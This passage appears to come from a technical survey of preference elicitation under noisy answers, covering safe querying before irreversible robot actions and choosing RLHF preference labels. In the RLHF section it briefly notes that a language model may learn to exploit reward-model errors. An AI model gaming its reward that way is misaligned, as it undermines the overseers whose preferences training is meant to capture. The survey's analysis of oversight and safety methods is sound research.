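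The two answers could not have contradicted each other. The current solution strategy compares the recommended option with a rival that would beat it under some remaining utility function, so either answer fits at least one of the remaining functions. A question that could expose the mistake, such as "duck or ham?", seems pointless because ham wins under every remaining weight. Destercke (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in preference modelling* that the method converges quickly, but that its guarantees hold only if nobody makes a mistake and that, by construction, it cannot detect one.

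### How often errors spoil the recommendation

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, used simulations to measure the harm done by wrong answers. Each simulated user had to find the best of 1,000 options, scored on three to six criteria, by comparing pairs. Every answer had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, however obvious the choice. They tested three methods with 100 users per setting: the current solution strategy, a Bayesian method that chooses questions by value of information, and their own method, which counts how many answers each set of weights contradicts.

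| Criteria | Regret: questions | Regret: best option found | Chance that no answer was wrong | Value of information: questions | Value of information: best option found | Counting mistakes: questions | Counting mistakes: best option found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 60% | 62% | 12.1 | 97% | 10.7 | 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 34% | 44% | 17.9 | 99% | 22.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 34% | 28% | 26.5 | 97% | 30.4 | 97% |
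| 6 | 16.7 | 28% | 17% | 35.9 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% |

The fourth column, 0.9 to the power of the average number of questions, approximates the chance that every answer was right. The success rates of regret-based elicitation roughly match it, which suggests the method usually succeeded when every answer was right and usually failed otherwise. With 100 runs per setting, chance could account for differences of about ten points. At six criteria, however, the method found the best option more often than error-free runs alone would explain, so some wrong answers must have been harmless.

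Regret-based elicitation asked by far the fewest questions, but this is no advantage here because wrong answers often made it stop too early. The noise-tolerant methods asked two to three times as many questions, and they needed the extra answers to compensate for the wrong ones.

The test counts a recommendation as correct only if it is the best option. A system that recommends the second-best of 1,000 options fails, even if the user would hardly notice the difference. Because the method limits the worst loss, the test should also measure how much users lose.

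### Averaging regret over probabilities

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, did measure the loss. They also repaired the method by replacing the feasible set with a probability distribution, as in the robot studies. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a broad distribution over the weights and draw 100 sets of weights from it.
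2. For each pair of options x and y, calculate how much better y is than x under each set of weights, counting zero where y is worse. The average is the expected regret of x against y.
3. Find the option whose expected regret against its strongest rival is smallest, and ask the user to compare the two.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule, assuming that the user is more likely to err when the options are close in value. Then draw new weights and repeat until the smallest expected regret settles down.

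The regret in step 3 is never larger than expected regret as defined earlier, because step 3 compares x with the same rival under every set of weights, while expected regret compares x with the best option under each set.

The example of the three plans shows how the update helps, under the simpler assumption that one answer in ten is wrong. Before asking, the system thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is worth at least 6.5. The overseer's mistaken yes raises this to 90 percent. The expected regret of A against B is then 0.09, but a system that trusted the answer completely would put it at 0.004. If the system asks again and gets a correct no, the chance returns to 50 percent. Another correct no lowers it to 10 percent, and the system switches to B.

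Bourdache and her co-authors simulated users choosing a set of items from 100, with a weight limit and five objectives. About 24 percent of the users' answers were wrong. In three quarters of the 50 test problems, an earlier method that minimises ordinary minimax regret never recommended a selection worth more than 90 percent of the best one. It did not exceed 94 percent in any problem. From the sixth question onward, the Bayesian version reached at least 95 percent in three quarters of the problems. It needed more questions than the ordinary method and about four seconds of computing between questions.

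So some of the failures Escamocher and colleagues counted were probably worse than near misses, although the two studies used different problems and error rates. The comparison also favours the Bayesian version, because the simulated users made mistakes in exactly the way the system assumed they would. Each user cared about only one of the five objectives, which made the first recommendation especially poor. On another problem, assigning 50 people to five shared resources, the Bayesian version's average score with noisy answers was as low as 0.86 from the fourth question.

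### Counting contradictions

A Bayesian method needs a starting distribution and a lot of computation. Escamocher and colleagues avoid both by asking how many mistakes the user would have made if a given set of weights were the true one. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw several thousand sets of weights at random. The main tests used 4,000.
2. After each answer, add one mistake to every set of weights that would have led to the opposite answer.
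3. Treat a set of weights as plausible if it has at most two mistakes more than the set with the fewest.
4. If all plausible sets agree on the best option, recommend it. Otherwise ask the user to compare two options that are best under different plausible sets.

The stopping rule is a form of regret-based elicitation because it waits until the recommended option has a max regret of zero over all plausible weights. Escamocher and colleagues suggest that a system could stop earlier, once this max regret falls below a small threshold. Unlike the ordinary method, this method allows the true weights to recover after a wrong answer counts against them, because later correct answers count against competing sets of weights.

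Suppose a rival set of weights disagrees with the true weights on ten of the questions asked so far, and each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. On average, the rival has nine mistakes on those questions and the true weights have one. The rival comes within two mistakes of the true weights only if the user answers at least four of the ten questions wrongly, which happens about 1.3 percent of the time.

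The method took 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian one. It also needs about 16 seconds of preparation, once for each list of options. A slower version chooses the question that splits the plausible weights most evenly. With six criteria, this version needed an average of 28.4 questions instead of 35.9, and it still found the best option every time.

In a separate test with four criteria and 10,000 sets of weights, the faster version found the best option in all 100 runs at error rates up to 15 percent. Its success rate fell to 94 percent when a fifth of the answers were wrong and to 88 percent when a quarter were. A designer who expects this many errors can allow more than two extra mistakes, but this requires more questions.

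Escamocher and colleagues prove that the chance of recommending the best option approaches 100 percent as this allowance grows. The proof requires that one of the sampled sets of weights gives the same answers as the user's true weights, and that the system would eventually repeat every question if it never stopped. The chance of error may vary between questions and may even rise with experience, but it has to stay below some limit that is less than one half. In one of their examples, a user has a 4 percent chance of getting a question wrong the first time, and this chance climbs towards 8 percent with every mistake on the same question.

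Other methods also tolerate contradictions. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) fits a utility function that agrees with the answers as far as possible but may violate some of them.

### An allowance for near-ties

Vayanos and colleagues, who worked on housing policy in Los Angeles, kept the worst-case approach and loosened the constraints instead. Normally, if someone prefers x to y, the system concludes that u(x) is at least u(y). In their method it concludes only that

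u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε,

where ε is the error in that answer. Each answer has its own ε, and together they may add up to at most Γ, the error budget. The system then calculates max regret over every utility function that some division of the budget can reconcile with the answers.

The same idea works for the question about plan A. The overseer said that A was worth at least 6.5 when it was worth 4.5, an error of 2 units:

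| Error budget | Lowest value of A still possible | Max regret of A | Does the limit cover the true loss of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

A larger budget makes the guarantee safer but less useful. An overseer who never makes mistakes would have to answer extra questions to get the limit back down to 0.5.

To set the budget, Vayanos and colleagues assume that random disturbances affect how a person values each option and partly cancel out. The budget then grows with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions only doubles the budget.

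The method allows for someone picking the slightly worse of two similar options, but not for someone pressing the wrong button when the difference is large. Vayanos and colleagues consider this more realistic than an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which limits the number of wrong answers but not how wrong each can be. Mistakes between near-equal options also do less harm. Suppose the sandwich customer had a flavour weight of 0.65, so that fish was worth 6.6 and duck 6.5, and mistakenly chose duck. The system would then recommend duck, which is worth only 0.5 less to them than ham. When the customer with a weight of 0.9 mistakenly chose fish, the system recommended cheese, which would have left them 3.6 worse off if they had stopped there.

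Vayanos and colleagues tested their questions on randomly generated problems against random selection and four methods from the literature. Their figures average over different numbers of questions:

| Measure | Robust regret method | Random selection | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guaranteed regret (scaled) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Average true rank of the recommended option | 1.72 | 2.56 | 1.95 |
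| Worst true rank of the recommended option | 4.37 | 7.74 | 5.57 |

The method's lead is largest on guaranteed regret, which only this method was built to reduce. On average, its recommendation ranked less than one place higher than random selection's, but in the worst cases the difference was more than three places.

They then applied the method to 25 possible policies for allocating housing in Los Angeles, each described by 17 measures of fairness, effectiveness and simplicity. The policies' estimated results came from the records of 22,165 homeless adults, but simulated officials answered the questions. After seven questions, the system always recommended the best policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they weren't. When the system had to fix all its questions in advance, one well-chosen question gave a better guarantee than ten random questions usually did, whether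 or not the answers were consistent.

In practice nobody knows how inconsistent an official's answers will be. When the designers assumed the wrong amount of noise in the answers, the worst rank of the recommended policy changed by about half a place on average if the system adapted its questions to earlier answers, and by 2.4 places if it fixed all the questions in advance. These tests varied the amount of noise but not the kind, so they don't show what would happen if officials made large mistakes on easy questions.

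### Degrees of confidence

Adam and Destercke use possibility theory, which gives each set of weights a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. A degree of 1 means nothing counts against those weights. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a system with no information can give every set of weights a degree of 1.

Each answer comes with a confidence level, which either the user states or the designer sets. If the customer prefers fish to duck with a confidence of 0.7, weights that contradict this answer drop to a possibility of 0.3. The system then calculates max regret at each level of possibility and averages the results:

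| Flavour weights considered | Share of the average | Max regret of cheese | Max regret of ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two thirds, as the answer implies | 0.7 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Any | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.97 | 2.3 |

The system still recommends cheese, but with an averaged regret of 1.97 instead of 0.67. More importantly, it next asks the customer to choose between cheese and duck, because duck is now the strongest rival to cheese. The ordinary method would never have asked about duck again. The customer truthfully picks duck. The system then favours ham and asks about ham and duck, and the customer picks duck again.

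This last answer implies a flavour weight of at least 0.7, while the mistaken one implied at most two thirds. If all three answers have a confidence of 0.7 and the system keeps the lowest possibility each set of weights has received, no set has a possibility above 0.3. The system measures inconsistency as 1 minus the highest remaining possibility, so the inconsistency here is 0.7. The system has detected a contradiction but can't yet identify which answer caused it.

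A Bayesian system rescales its probabilities after each answer so that they add up to 1. Adam and Destercke object that this hides contradictions. The objection has some force, but a Bayesian system could also record how unlikely each answer was and raise an alarm when too many are surprising.

According to Adam and Destercke, the averaged regret is an upper bound on the real loss only if the user makes no errors. Contradictory answers can also lower the averaged regret, because the calculation counts regret as zero at any level where no weights remain. The system therefore stops when the inconsistency of the answers exceeds a separate limit. Escamocher and colleagues consider the method computationally demanding, while Adam and Destercke describe exact calculation as manageable for a limited number of questions.

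Once a system has found a contradiction, Adam and Destercke (2022) propose sorting the answers into the largest consistent groups. The customer's three answers form two such groups. One contains "fish over duck" and "duck over cheese", and the other contains "duck over cheese" and "duck over ham". Asking about fish and duck again would help show which group to trust. The method needs no information about which answers are reliable, but the number of possible groups doubles with every answer and exceeds a million with twenty answers.

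### Asking the same question again

The simplest protection is to repeat a question and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time (2.7 percent from exactly two errors and 0.1 percent from three). The system needs to ask a third time only if the first two answers disagree, so it asks 2.18 times on average.

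Repeating questions and taking the majority answer is an inefficient use of the overseer's time. With five criteria, regret-based elicitation asked about 12 questions and had a 28 percent chance of getting only right answers. Taking majorities would have raised that chance to about 71 percent but required about 26 questions. The Bayesian method also asked about 26 questions but found the best option in 97 percent of runs. Unlike repeated questions, different questions can provide new information while also checking one another.

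In the model used by Vayanos and colleagues, repeating a question has no benefit. They assume that the answers will be as unhelpful as the error budget allows, so a new question is always at least as good as an old one. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on whether errors are independent. Someone who hears the same question twice in five minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it, and the system would then learn very little from the second answer.

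### Systematic bias

Repeating a question can't correct a systematic bias, because the bias pushes a person's answers in the same direction each time. Suppose a glossy brochure makes the overseer think plan A is worth 6.5 units when it is worth 4.5. They will give the same answer however often the system asks. A Bayesian system that assumes each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong would assign 99.9 percent probability to the false answer after receiving it three times. The guarantee that Escamocher and colleagues proved doesn't apply either, because the overseer's chance of answering this question wrongly is close to 100 percent.

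Some of the robot studies aimed for easier questions, which reduce slips but don't remove this kind of bias. Noisy labels from crowd workers have the same problem if many workers share a bias.

Some biases affect only one type of question. Misjudging the odds in a gamble, for example, distorts answers to bound questions but not a direct choice between two apartments. A system can look for such a bias by asking about the same values in another form and checking whether the answers agree. But the brochure would affect the direct choice between A and B too, because the overseer would compare 6.5 with 6 and pick A. No set of answers could reveal the error, because they would all fit a person who really valued A at 6.5.

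A system can also cause systematic errors by assuming the wrong kind of utility function. Suppose a customer dislikes a low score on either flavour or price, so the lower score gets 70 percent of the weight and the higher gets 30 percent. A sandwich that scores 4 on both is worth 4, while one that scores 10 on one and 0 on the other is worth 3. The customer would therefore choose the balanced sandwich over either extreme one. No fixed weights for flavour and price can explain both choices, because one of the extreme sandwiches would always be worth at least 5.

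An ordinary regret-based system would observe only one of the choices. If the customer prefers the balanced sandwich to the tasty, expensive one, the system infers that the flavour weight is at most 0.4. The cheap, tasteless sandwich must then be worth at least 6, so the system recommends it without asking. The customer gets a worse sandwich than the balanced one despite answering truthfully.

*Handling inconsistency caused by a inadequate preferential model choice* reports that the possibilistic method can detect a wrong model of this kind, and examines what happens when the system switches to another model partway through. The inconsistency measure alone isn't enough to decide whether to switch, because a careless answer and a wrong model both raise it. Repeating the question helps distinguish the two, since a careless customer will probably change their answer and a customer with unusual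 preferences will probably repeat it.

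## Asking before side effects and irreversible mistakes

Some mistakes can't be corrected later, such as breaking an heirloom or making a fatal error in surgery, so a system that could make one has to ask before it acts. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions a robot should ask about the side effects of its plans. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help.

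### Side effects the user never mentioned

A user who sends a household robot to fetch the laundry probably won't mention the rug or the vase. Zhang and colleagues describe the home by its features, such as whether a rug is clean or a door is closed, and sort them into three groups:

- Free features, which the robot knows it may change, such as its own position
- Locked features, which it knows it must not change
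- Unknown features, which nobody has told it about

The robot can predict what each action will change and how long each plan will take, so it can plan as in any Markov decision process. It doesn't know which changes the user would mind. Until the user gives permission, it treats every unknown feature as locked.

Suppose the robot has to carry laundry to the washing machine, and the rug, the hall door, a chair and a vase are all unknown features.

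| Route | Unknown features it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug and through the hall door | Rug, door | 8 |
| Across the rug, moving the chair | Rug, chair | 9 |
| Around the rug, moving the chair | Chair | 12 |
| Across the rug | Rug | 14 |
| Across the rug, moving the vase | Rug, vase | 16 |
| The long way round | None | 20 |

Without asking, the robot has to take the long way round.

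### Finding the features that matter

The robot never needs to ask about the vase. The only route that moves it also crosses the rug, and a user who allows that also allows the plain rug route, which is two minutes faster. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best plan would change it under some combination of permissions. Checking all combinations for four features takes 16 rounds of planning, and each further feature doubles the number. Their algorithm usually needs fewer:

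1. Plan as if every unknown feature were free. The best route changes the rug and the door, so both are relevant.
2. Lock the rug and plan again. The best route now moves the chair, so the chair is relevant too.
3. Go through the other combinations of relevant features, skipping any whose best route is already known. Locking only the chair, for example, leaves the 8-minute route available.
4. Stop when every combination is covered and no new features have appeared.

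In this home, five rounds of planning are enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every relevant feature. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each relevant feature, but not with each irrelevant one.

### Choosing what to ask about

The user allows one interruption, in which the robot can ask about k features. Zhang and colleagues define the regret of a query by comparing it with other queries:

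max regret of a query = the most time that a different query about k features could have saved, whatever the user turns out to allow.

Shortcuts that change more than k features don't count, because no single query could have cleared them. If the robot can ask about two features, the main candidates are:

| Ask about | Worst case: the user allows only | Minutes after this query | Minutes after the best other query | Max regret |
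|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and chair | Rug and door | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Rug and door | Chair | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Door and chair | Rug and door | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot should ask about the rug and the chair, even though the fastest route uses the rug and the door. Permission for the rug or the chair is useful by itself, while permission for the door is useful only together with permission for the rug. Choosing by value of information gives the same answer if the user is equally likely to allow or refuse each change, because asking about the rug and the chair then saves 6.25 minutes on average, compared with 4.5 and 4 for the other pairs.

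As with the hospital robot, maximin can't rank the queries, because the user might refuse everything. Information gain can't rank them either, because under the same probabilities every pair of features, including pairs that contain the vase, gives two bits.

With many features, scoring every set takes too long, so the algorithm skips sets that cannot beat one it has already scored. Once it finds that asking about the rug and the door has a max regret of 8 because of the chair route, it can skip every other pair that leaves out the chair, since those pairs would have at least as much regret in the same case.

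### Tests with carpets

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet saved effort, but the robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to make dirty. There was always a path without carpets. The method found queries as good as those found by exhaustive search, and took much less time than that search as k grew.

A greedy rule, which starts with the features that the best plan changes, was often as good as the new method when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random queries worked well. The new method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. If the robot could ask about all the relevant carpets, doing so gave the best query, so part of the benefit comes from discarding irrelevant features. The tests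 did not include an information-gain rule, and they used simulated answers that were always right instead of real users.

In a variant, the robot could also ask whether it might open a door if it closed the door afterwards. Under the greedy rule, the robot used both its questions on one door, asking whether it could open the door and whether it could leave it open. Under the minimax-regret rule, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door took only one extra step.

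The ban on changes without permission protects the vase. Regret plays no part in this, so a poorly chosen query only wastes time. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use approximations to choose queries in larger problems without weakening the safety guarantee. The guarantee does depend on a complete list of features and accurate answers. A careless "yes" about the vase could lead to irreversible damage.

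If errors are independent, requiring two separate yeses before any irreversible change would cut mistaken permissions from 10 to 1 percent but raise mistaken refusals from 10 to 19 percent.

### When no safe plan is known

The regret method needs a safe plan to fall back on, such as a longer route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers robots that start without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it uses probabilities to keep the expected number of questions low.

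Suppose both routes in another home cross a rug. One also goes through a door, and the other requires moving a chair. The user has a 50 percent chance of allowing the robot to cross the rug, and a 60 percent chance each of allowing it to use the door or move the chair. If the robot starts with the action the user is most likely to allow, it asks about the door or the chair first and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the rug, it needs 1.7 on average, because a no rules out both routes.

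The 2020 method scores each question by its expected progress towards both possible outcomes. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, it asked almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, the best possible strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

### An agent with a mentor

Zhang's robot knows its home and everything it could disturb there. Plaut and colleagues assume much less. Their agent faces one situation after another for T rounds, and in each it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The chances multiply:

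chance of a safe run = the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round 1 × the chance in round 2 × … × the chance in round T.

If each round carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37 percent. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of a safe run minus the agent's chance. Ordinary learning theory requires only that average regret per round fall towards zero, a standard that allows one fatal mistake in a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to fall towards zero as runs get longer.

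The agent never observes how risky an action was. It learns only from the mentor, relying on the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one (local generalisation). If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

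### Why asking less and less can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. Such an agent almost surely causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Only an agent that keeps asking in a substantial share of rounds might avoid this.

The proof places the situations on a line and cuts it into short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other slightly risky, and a coin toss determines which. Asking in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others. Local generalisation doesn't help, because both actions are safe at the boundaries between sections, so the safe action can switch there without a sudden jump in risk.

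The agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked, and it guesses wrong about half the time. With shorter sections, each mistake is less dangerous, but the agent's questions cover a smaller share of the line. The proof balances the two by making the number of sections larger than the number of questions but smaller than the number of rounds. If L is 1 and the agent asks T^(2/3) questions, the approximate results are:

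| Rounds | Questions | Sections | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 68% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 98% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | over 99.99% |

The agent asks far more questions in the longer runs, yet its chances get worse.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's behaviour

The negative result depends on the mentor's behaviour having no learnable pattern. Suppose instead that the mentor lifts every object below some weight and leaves heavier ones alone. Once the agent sees the mentor lift a 2-kilogram object and leave a 3-kilogram one, it is unsure only about the weights in between.

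Learning theorists measure the complexity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For weight limits it is 1, since no limit would make the mentor lift 3 kilograms but not 2. The VC dimension grows without bound in the negative proof.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the share of rounds with a question fall towards zero if the mentor's rule belongs to a known set with finite VC dimension. The situations must also be spread out enough that an opponent can't keep picking the hardest ones. If an opponent can do that, the set of rules has to meet a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. In outline, their algorithm works like this:

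1. Give every candidate rule a weight. Ask the mentor at random moments and reduce the weight of rules that disagree with the answer.
2. In each round, draw a rule according to the weights and note which action it recommends.
3. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If it is too different from the current one, ask the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

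The proof shows that the weights keep mistakes infrequent and that the similarity check keeps the risk of each one low, because even a wrong action is one that the mentor took in a similar situation. With suitable settings, the number of mistakes times the risk of each falls towards zero. The number of questions also stays low, since only a limited number of situations can all be very different from one another.

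*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where they can't get back from some states. Many earlier guarantees measure an agent's performance only from its current state, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because all its remaining actions are equally bad. This paper compares the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent in every later round. It proves that an algorithm with the general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

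These guarantees have three practical weaknesses:

- **The mentor has to be reliable.** The agent only learns to do nearly as well as the mentor, so a careless mentor makes the guarantee worthless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task at all.
- **The agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly.** Two X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres may look alike, but if the cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the agent must treat them as different.
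- **The rate of asking may fall very slowly.** In the 2025 result, it falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the agent asks in a tenth of rounds after 10,000 rounds if n is 1. If n is 10, this takes 10²² rounds.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### What to ask and when to ask

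The household robot chooses between questions before it starts work. The agent with a mentor can ask only one question, "What would you do here?", and decides each round whether to ask it.

| | Robot with side effects | Agent with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows at the start | Its plans and everything they would change | A set of rules that includes the mentor's |
| Reason for asking | The answer could allow a better plan | The situation is unfamiliar, or a random check is due |
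| Role of regret | Chooses the question | Measures performance afterwards |
| What a poor choice of questions costs | Time | Possibly a catastrophe |

Only the household robot uses regret-based elicitation. The agent with a mentor may ask questions whose answers don't matter, because it doesn't know which mistakes are dangerous. For example, if it has never handled a cushion, it may ask how to carry one, although dropping it does no harm.

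The household robot, by contrast, will never ask whether the cat may go outside if its designers left the cat off the list of features. A designer could combine the methods by having the robot use regret to choose which listed side effects to ask about, and call a mentor when it meets something the list doesn't cover.

### Why irreversible losses favour the worst case

Averaging over good and bad outcomes makes sense when later gains can make up for earlier losses. A robot that takes a slow route may recover the time on later trips, but faster trips won't restore an heirloom it has broken.

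Irreversible losses also make it hard to get the probabilities that averaging requires. A system usually learns how likely a loss is by trying an action many times. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries one to find out may be stuck with low reward, unable to use what it learned.

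Waiting also keeps both choices open. If the user is out, the robot can leave the vase alone and move it tomorrow, but if it breaks the vase today, it can't undo that. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Asking the overseer is one such option, and it takes little effort.

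An averaging system with good probabilities would often be careful too. Suppose breaking the vase is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, and a shortcut past it saves 12. At a 1 percent risk of breaking it, the expected loss is 100 minutes, so the system avoids the shortcut. At 0.01 percent, the expected loss is 1 minute, so the system takes the shortcut. The decision depends on a small probability that the robot has no safe way to measure. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes being unable to give scenarios sharp probabilities from caring more about bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Both are grounds for pessimism, but the robot's case for caution rests mainly on the lack of sharp probabilities.

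Minimax regret alone is not enough if the possible loss has no limit. Every plan that might break the vase then has unlimited maximum regret, so the criterion rejects them all equally. Zhang's ban on changes without permission avoids this problem.

### What caution costs

The household robot may spend 20 minutes on an 8-minute job even though the user wouldn't have minded any of the shortcuts. Without a mentor, the loss can be greater. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, with no limit on how bad the policy's results could be. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far from familiar, no agent can learn safely, and it has to keep doing nothing even when acting would have helped.

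A mentor reduces this drawback but does not remove it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which also believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor if it sees at least a 2/(L + 1) chance that the reward will be −L from now on, which is a 0.2 percent chance when L is 999.

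Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor in almost all rounds. If L is large enough, the agent is also never the first to cause a catastrophe that a short computer program could detect. Each extra bit in that program's length doubles the L required, so protecting against more complicated harms makes the agent more timid. The agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it can't achieve anything unprecedented unless a mentor does so first. It is a theoretical ideal that no computer could run exactly.

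Avoiding the worst case can even create new dangers. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns against eliminating a worst case when doing so would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks. The models from Zhang's and Liaw's teams leave out much of this problem because they count only the harm an agent causes by acting. A robot that waits for permission to move a chair while a pan catches fire makes no unauthorized changes, but the fire may still destroy the user's kitchen.

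## Choosing which preference labels to collect for language models

Developers train language models on many preference labels. To produce each label, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The annotator is the overseer, and each pair of answers is a query.

Choosing which labels to collect matters because there are far more pairs of answers than anyone could read. If 30 models each answer 60,000 prompts, each prompt yields 435 pairs, or about 26 million in total. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) points out that some labels also need an expert's careful judgement, for example in medical assistance.

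### From a comparison to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method, which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. This number, r(x, y), estimates how good answer y is for prompt x. They fit it to the labels by assuming logistic noise, so that annotators err more often when two answers are close in value:

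chance that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

In the second stage, the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

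Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, the best model under the penalised objective satisfies

r(x, y) = τ × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that is the same for every answer to x,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels when an annotator compares two answers, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

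### Rules for picking a pair

One kind of uncertainty rule picks the pair that is closest to a tie under the current reward model. Another picks the pair whose difference in reward has the widest plausible range. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair whose order is most in doubt, meaning the one whose range extends furthest across zero.

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the information in a comparison depends on how much the features differ and on p, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first answer. With a single feature it is

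information = p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)².

If the reward equals a single feature, pairs of responses whose feature values differ by 0.5, 2 and 5 have Fisher information of 0.06, 0.42 and 0.17 under the Bradley-Terry model. Of these, the pair with the moderate difference is the most informative. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. With many features, the D-optimality rule picks the batch of pairs that most shrinks the region where the true weights could lie.

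Most bandit methods look for the best answer and try to show good ones along the way, so they tend to pair two answers that both seem strong. Large-gap rules do the opposite and pair an answer that is probably excellent with one that is probably poor. The rules can disagree completely about the same four pairs:

| Pair of answers | Estimated difference in reward | Plausible range | Rule that picks it |
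|---|---|---|---|
| Two excellent answers | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Closest to a tie; bandit methods |
| Two average answers | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | Order most in doubt |
| A good answer and an unusual one | 4.0 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Widest range |
| An excellent answer and a useless one | 6.5 | 6.0 to 7.0 | Largest gap |

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preference labels to collect, on two datasets and three language models, using existing reward models in place of annotators. Two versions of D-optimality produced the best and most stable reward models, and both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Under every rule, the reward models learned faster when annotators could also compare answers to different prompts.

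### Why two strong answers teach little

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models of very different sizes answer each prompt. Each selection rule picked two answers, and a language model judge scored them from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The researchers used each rule's pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Before training, the language model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks and the reward model scored 0.290 on its own benchmark.

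| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average score, preferred answer | Average score, rejected answer | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson Sampling (bandit, minimises regret) | 2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit, minimises regret) | 2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
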